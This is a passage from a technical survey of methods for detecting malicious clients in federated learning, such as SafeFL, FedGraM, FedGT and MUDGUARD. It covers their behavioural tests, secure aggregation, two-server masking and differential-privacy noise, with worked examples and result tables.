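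The check multiplies client $k$'s last-layer gradient by its loss to get a vector $x_k$. If $\alpha$ is the average of these vectors over all clients, a group $S$ of clients gets the score

$$U(S) = \lVert \alpha\rVert_2^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} x_k - \alpha \Big\rVert_2^2$$

*Secure-CHG* measures a client's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average change in a group's score when the client joins, taken over every order in which the clients could join. It derives a formula that avoids trying all these orders. The server gives no weight to clients with negative or very small contributions and adjusts the others' weights according to their past contributions.

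The table shows percentages averaged over rounds 21 to 50 of the dog-and-cat test.

| Defence | Dogs classified as cats | Dogs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47.1 | 19.5 | 60.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 42.0 | 27.6 | 61.1 |
| Statistical filters only | 33.1 | 35.8 | 61.3 |
| Contribution check only | 67.3 | 0.01 | 52.6 |
| Secure-CHG | 18.8 | 49.9 | 60.5 |

The combination worked best, but the contribution check on its own was worse than no defence. According to the paper, malicious clients took over the early rounds and built up high contribution scores. The formula for $\alpha$, the standard by which the server judges every client, suggests how. If eight honest clients each have a loss of 0.5, two malicious ones each have a loss of 3 and all gradients are equally long, the malicious clients supply 60 per cent of the weight in $\alpha$.

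The loss also becomes misleading if the attack succeeds. Once the model classifies dogs as cats, its loss is higher on the honest clients' correctly labelled dogs than on the malicious clients' relabelled ones. The check is meant to take over when the early filters fail, but it depends on those filters to keep the attack from taking hold.

Secure-CHG's results in other tests were mixed. A backdoor attack succeeded on triggered images 9.4 per cent of the time with Secure-CHG, 20.3 per cent with the trimmed mean and 23.4 per cent with plain averaging. On medical images, label flipping succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time with Secure-CHG and 9.5 per cent with plain averaging, so the attack had little effect even without a defence. On images of steel defects, Secure-CHG had the lowest attack success rate, at 24.9 per cent, but the median gave a more accurate model overall (56.0 against 52.4 per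 cent). The paper reports no false positive rates.

Secure-CHG needs no test data, but the server must rely on the losses that clients report. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, abrupt spikes exposed a client that falsified its loss. That test does not show whether a server would detect a false report without spikes. An honest client with rare data also has a high loss, and *Secure-CHG* leaves distinguishing such clients from malicious ones to future work.

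### SafeFL: testing models on synthetic data

In SafeFL, the server measures the loss itself. Since it has no access to the clients' data, Dou and colleagues have it construct a small test set from the history of the shared model:

1. For the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models with k-means, averages the largest cluster and saves each resulting shared model.
2. It creates 100 artificial examples with artificial labels, picks a saved model at random and trains it on them for 15 steps.
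3. It compares the result with the model that the real clients had produced 15 rounds later, and adjusts the examples and labels to reduce the squared distance between the two.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 between 5,000 and 10,000 times, picking a new starting model each time.
5. From then on, it computes the loss of each client's model on the artificial examples. The SafeFL-CL version groups the losses with Mean-Shift and keeps the largest group.

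The examples do not have to look like real data. They only have to be examples on which honest and malicious models perform differently.

On CIFAR-10, with 30 of 100 clients malicious, SafeFL-CL classified 95 to 100 per cent of clients correctly under six attacks, and it classified all of them correctly when there was no attack. Under the hardest attack, it scored 95 per cent, while the best of seven earlier detectors scored 85 per cent. It also scored at least 93 per cent at five levels of heterogeneity under three of the attacks. Unexpectedly, its lowest scores in that test came with IID data.

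These results depend on the number of artificial examples and the clustering algorithm. Under an attack that combined two methods, accuracy rose from 72 per cent with 10 artificial examples to 98 per cent with 150. Replacing Mean-Shift with DBSCAN in the last step reduced accuracy under one untargeted attack from 100 to 70 per cent, the accuracy of a detector that flags no clients.

SafeFL also relies partly on statistics of the updates. Its saved models are clean only if k-means excludes poisoned updates during the first 25 rounds, which requires the honest clients to form the largest cluster. If an attacker gets through at that stage, the artificial examples will reproduce the poisoned training. A low loss on 100 examples without the trigger also cannot rule out a backdoor.

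### FedGraM: checking whether a model separates classes

FedGraM needs real data, but only one example per class. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its final layers use this to choose a class. A good model gives images of different classes clearly different embeddings. The server runs its examples through each client's model, scales the embeddings to length 1 and arranges them as the rows of a matrix $P$. It then computes

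$$G = PP^\top$$

Each entry of this Gram matrix is the cosine similarity between two classes' embeddings. The model's score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With ten classes, the score is 3.2 if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other and 10 if they are all the same, so a high score means the model confuses classes. The server discards the 30 per cent of models with the highest scores and averages the rest. *FedGraM* found that, early in training, this score computed from 10 images separated malicious models from honest ones better than accuracy on 100 images did.

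In the main tests, the server picked 50 of 500 clients per round. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of clients malicious. RONI rejects models that reduce accuracy on the server's own data. The Fang attack pushes the shared model in the direction opposite to its progress.

| Attack | FedGraM | RONI | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little is Enough | 72.6 | 62.4 | 48.8 |
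| Fang | 73.9 | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| Min-Max | 73.1 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

When only 5 per cent of clients were malicious, RONI was never more than 2.4 points behind. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached during training, so they would not show whether an attack later ruined the model.

FedGraM protects the model well here but identifies malicious clients poorly. With 5 malicious clients among 50, the server discards 15 models, at least 10 of them honest. Its false positive rate is therefore at least 22 per cent, and 30 per cent when nobody attacks. Accuracy without an attack stayed close to that of plain averaging, probably because each round still had 35 models to average. Most of the wrongly discarded models may come from clients that hold only a few classes, since these models have had less training in separating the other classes.

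The server's examples also have to cover enough of the classes. When they covered half the classes or fewer, FedGraM failed to defend against MinSum, a close relative of Min-Max. The method is meant for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, not for backdoors.

When malicious clients knew the method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nearly uniform data fell to 22 per cent. Replacing the average with a trimmed mean after the filtering step restored it to 72 per cent, because the malicious updates that passed the behavioural test were statistically far from the honest ones. With very heterogeneous data, the same change raised accuracy from 41 to 66 per cent.

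GradCAM-AE, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, combines a technique that maps which parts of an image a model relies on with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Like SafeFL and FedGraM, it can use information that norms and cosines discard. But a submitted model's parameters determine its behaviour, so no test of that behaviour can have a lower error rate than the best possible test of the complete updates, and the two hospitals with the same false labels would still get the same result.

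## Detection when individual updates are hidden

Most detectors require access to each client's update, but many operators hide updates from the server because an update can reveal the data it was computed from.

Suppose a client computes its gradient on one image, using a network with a single layer. As in the label-flipping example, the gradient for an output neuron's weights is $\delta_i a$. The gradient for the neuron's constant is $\delta_i$, so the server can divide the first gradient by the second to get the input $a$, which is the image. Larger batches and deeper networks make recovery harder, but it is still possible. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the server starts with dummy examples and adjusts them until their gradient matches the client's. This attack can recover images pixel by pixel and text token by token.

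### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides individual updates by showing the server only their sum. In the standard protocol, as *DisAgg* (2026) describes it, each pair of clients agrees on a secret key and uses it to generate the same random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 1, 2 and 30, and all numbers wrap around at 100. A and B share the mask 57, A and C share 22, and B and C share 81.

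| Client | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +57 + 22 | 80 |
| B | 2 | −57 + 81 | 26 |
| C | 30 | −22 − 81 | 27 (−73 + 100) |
| Sum | 33 | 0 | 133, which wraps to 33 |

The masks cancel exactly, so the model trains just as it would without them, as *SecFD-FL* (2026) points out. Each masked update on its own looks like uniformly random numbers to the server, according to *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026).

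If C drops out before sending anything, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) explains that the server then collects enough pieces of C's secret key from other clients to recompute C's masks and remove them from the sum.

C's update is 15 times as large as B's, but the server receives 27 and 26. Three honest updates of 11 would also add up to 33. Any change in one client's update can be offset by a change in another's, so no calculation on the sum can recover the norm of one client's update or the cosine between two clients' updates. A mixture model would have one data point per round instead of one per client.

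### FedGT: testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from medical screening, where a laboratory can save tests by pooling samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups, runs secure aggregation within each group and tests each group's combined model. It then works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the results. The example below has six clients, of whom only D is malicious.

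| Group | Members | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Clean |
| 2 | A, D, E | Contaminated |
| 3 | B, D, F | Contaminated |
| 4 | C, E, F | Clean |

Groups 1 and 4 test clean, which clears every client except D. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the server knows that exactly one client is malicious, the probability that D is malicious is 98.9 per cent. But if the test of group 3 misses the contamination, A, D and E each have about a one in three chance of being malicious. If A and F are both malicious, all four groups are contaminated and the server cannot clear anyone.

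Overlapping groups also give clients less privacy than the group size suggests. If the server adds the sums of groups 1 and 2 and subtracts those of groups 3 and 4, only twice the difference between A's and F's models remains. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the clients get the same privacy as from secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any such combination. In this example $r$ is 2, although each group has three members. In their main experiments, they put 15 clients into eight groups of four, chosen so that $r$ is also 4.

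In FedGT, the server measures how well each group's model performs on 100 validation images and uses PCA to reduce weights from the model's last layer to one number. It clusters the groups by these two values, rather than by norm or cosine, and treats the best-performing cluster as clean. One version of FedGT then estimates how many clients are malicious and flags that many. The other flags every client whose probability of being malicious exceeds a threshold.

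On CIFAR-10, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the model classified nearly 40 per cent of horses as deer. That share fell to 25 per cent with RFA, a robust aggregation rule that works with secure aggregation, to 18 per cent with the first version of FedGT and to 5 per cent with the second.

Identification was much less precise than the last figure suggests. Xhemrishi and colleagues report an error measure that they define as half the share of clients misclassified. Doubling it gives a misclassification rate of 18 per cent for the first version and 28 per cent for the second, averaged over tests with different numbers of malicious clients. If those numbers ranged from one to five, a detector that flagged nobody would have misclassified 20 per cent of clients on average. The second version therefore seems to have protected the model by excluding many honest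 clients along with the malicious ones.

On ISIC2019, a heterogeneous collection of skin images, both versions of FedGT reduced the attack's success more than removing all the malicious clients and no others did. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT also removed honest clients whose unusual data biased the model. This improved the results they measured, but the same kind of exclusion harmed the rare-disease hospital.

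FedGT adds little overhead because the server tests the groups only once, in the first or fifth round, and that round takes about twice the usual communication. A client that starts its attack later would escape detection. With more than five malicious clients, the chance that every group is contaminated exceeds 20 per cent, even if they are placed at random. The decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of tests, so the method suits dozens of organisations but not thousands of phones.

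A server could instead test groups of clients with gradient statistics, but the honest members of a group would make a malicious one harder to detect. Some features add up across clients, such as the component of an update along a fixed direction. If one malicious client differs from honest ones by three standard deviations on such a feature, the sum over four clients shifts by the same amount, but its standard deviation is twice as large. The shift is then only 1.5 standard deviations of the sum, and the lowest possible error rate rises from 7 to 23 per cent.

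### Two servers that compute norms and cosines

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, recover the usual features without showing any server an update. Each client adds a random mask $r$ to its gradient $g$ and sends $g + r$ to the first server. The second server knows $r$ but never receives $g + r$. Together they use the identity

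$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert g+r\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,(g+r)\cdot r$$

If the gradient is (3, 4) and the mask is (10, −2), the first server holds their sum, (13, 2). The gradient's squared norm equals the squared norm of the sum plus the squared norm of the mask, minus twice the dot product of the sum and the mask. This is 173 + 104 − 2 × 126 = 25, so the gradient's norm is 5.

Neither server can compute the last term alone. The second server encrypts the mask with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The first server multiplies each encrypted entry by its own corresponding entry and adds the results, and the second server decrypts only the total.

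The servers can compute the cosine without encryption. The second server has a small trusted dataset, as in FLTrust, from which it computes a reference gradient. Each server takes the dot product of its own vector with the reference, and the difference between the two results is the dot product with $g$. With the reference (1, 0), the dot product is 13 − 10 = 3, so the cosine is 3/5.

Encrypting millions of entries is slow, so the servers first compress the vectors by multiplying them by a random matrix, which approximately preserves their lengths. By the formula Qin and colleagues use, about 330 numbers are enough to keep the squared norm within 20 per cent of its true value 99 per cent of the time, however large the model. They reduced ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters to about 1,100 numbers. Only the norm depends on the compression, so the error can slightly change the size of a cosine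 but not its sign.

Compression made the computation 25 to 35 times faster and cut traffic between the servers by a factor of 17. With up to 40 per cent of clients malicious, the final model's accuracy was about as stable as with unprotected FLTrust. Qin and colleagues report no detection rates, but the features are almost the same as without protection, so detection rates should be similar. The main weakness is that the method relies on the two servers not colluding. If they do, they can subtract the masks and read every update.

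### MUDGUARD: clustering on shared signs

MUDGUARD divides trust among at least three servers, fewer than half of which may be malicious. Each client reduces its update to signs, writes them as bits and splits every bit into random shares, one per server. For example, a 1 might become 0, 1 and 0, which combine to 1 under XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

Cosines are easy to compute when updates contain only signs. If two clients' updates have $d$ signs and differ in $p$ of them, their dot product is $d - 2p$ and their cosine is $1 - 2p/d$. The servers find the differing signs by applying XOR to their shares, without reconstructing either update. They then compare each client's list of cosines with every other client's and reveal only which pairs of clients are close enough to be neighbours, which DBSCAN uses to form clusters.

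MUDGUARD trains a separate model for each cluster of clients, so malicious clients harm only their own model even if they outnumber honest ones. It does not label any cluster as malicious, so an operator would need further evidence to identify the malicious clients.

For ResNet-18, a round took about 48 seconds, compared with 24 for ordinary federated learning, and traffic rose from 0.76 to 5.9 gigabytes. Most of this increase comes from protection against malicious servers. If all servers follow the protocol, the overhead is only about a second and 35 megabytes.

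A trusted auditor, as in SecureDyn-FL, avoids most of this computation by inspecting the updates on the server's behalf. The auditor can use any statistic, but it can also reconstruct training data from the updates, so clients have to trust it as they would otherwise have had to trust the server.

### Noise for differential privacy

Even a sum can reveal something about one person, so operators often add random noise. Differential privacy sets a limit on what anyone can infer from the result. In the definition that Le, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Malicious Clients and Honest-but-Curious Servers*, use, a procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if

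$$\Pr[M(d) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in O] + \delta$$

for every set of outputs $O$ and any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record or, for stronger protection, in one client's entire data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a tiny $\delta$, no outcome becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely because of that difference. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites a US government guide under which an $\varepsilon$ of at most 1 counts as strong privacy.

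Noise that the server adds to the sum does not affect the features of individual clients. But clients who do not trust the server have to add noise to their own updates, which widens the distribution of features among both honest and malicious clients.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates have a norm of 1. One attacker doubles the norm of its update. Another reverses an update whose cosine with a fixed reference was 0.5. Each client adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. The table shows the lowest possible error rate when half the clients are malicious.

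| Noise $\sigma$ | Doubled update, by norm | Reversed update, by cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 19 | 50% | 49% |

The norm fails first because it includes the noise in all million parameters, while the cosine is affected only by noise along the reference direction. The last row is roughly the noise level that strong privacy requires. To hide all of a client's data in one round, the standard formula sets $\sigma$ to at least $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance between two updates. If clients clip their updates to a norm of 2, $\Delta$ is 4, and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 with a $\delta$ of 0.00001 gives a $\sigma$ of about 19. Protecting single records takes less noise.

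Wang and colleagues measured how well MUDGUARD clustered clients with and without its protections, which include noise with an $\varepsilon$ of 5. They tested it on MNIST, with 60 of 100 clients malicious, and averaged the percentages of honest and malicious clients that it clustered correctly.

| Attack | Full updates, no protection | Signs only, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random updates | 100 | 98 |
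| Label flipping | 98 | 93 |
| Backdoor | 96 | 93 |
| Backdoor adapted to MUDGUARD | 99 | 96 |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | 90 | 87 |

The protections cause a loss of two to five points, but the test does not separate the effect of the noise from that of using only signs. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to using only signs.

Le and colleagues' server reduces the updates to two dimensions, clusters them with a version of DBSCAN whose radius grows with the noise level $\sigma$, and keeps the largest cluster. Once training had progressed, almost every update the server kept came from an honest client under sign-flipping, added-noise and simple backdoor attacks. This share, which they call precision, does not measure how many honest clients the server rejected.

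The noise in that experiment also seems to have been very weak. A comparison run with constant noise had a total noise scale of 1.98 over 99 rounds, or 0.02 per round. With the paper's clipping limit of 20 and learning rate of 0.1, its formula would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 200 in each round.

Stronger noise also makes the model easier to attack. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found that 5 to 10 per cent of clients could mount highly effective attacks on two private training methods at $\varepsilon = 0.75$, even under robust aggregation.

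Noise may especially harm honest clients with rare data. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, suggest that noise makes these clients' updates overlap more with malicious ones. They did not measure this overlap, and all ten of their clients had similar data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and median aggregation, their model recognised only 52.5 per cent of one rare type of network attack. The figure was about the same with and without malicious clients, so the noise and the shortage of examples probably explain most of the low recognition rate.

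### Choosing between them

| Method | What it reveals | Whom clients must trust | Main cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | One sum | No one with their own update | Keys shared between clients | None for individual clients |
| FedGT | Sums of a few clients | A server that follows the protocol | Double communication in one round | Rough, with many false positives |
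| Two servers | Each client's norm and cosine | Two servers not to collude | A second server and encryption | Probably almost unchanged |
| MUDGUARD | Which clients are similar | More than half of the servers | Twice the time, eight times the traffic | Slightly worse, and clusters have no labels |
| Trusted auditor | Every update, to the auditor | The auditor | An independent organisation | Unchanged |
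| Noise added by clients | Noisy updates | No one | A less accurate model | Worse as privacy improves |

The two-server method best suits the mixture models described earlier, because the second server receives the norms and cosines as ordinary numbers and could run EM on them without further encryption. However, these numbers can reveal private information. In the example with 25 hospitals, the second server would learn from a norm 24 times the usual one and a cosine of −1 that one hospital treats very different patients, even though it never sees that hospital's update.
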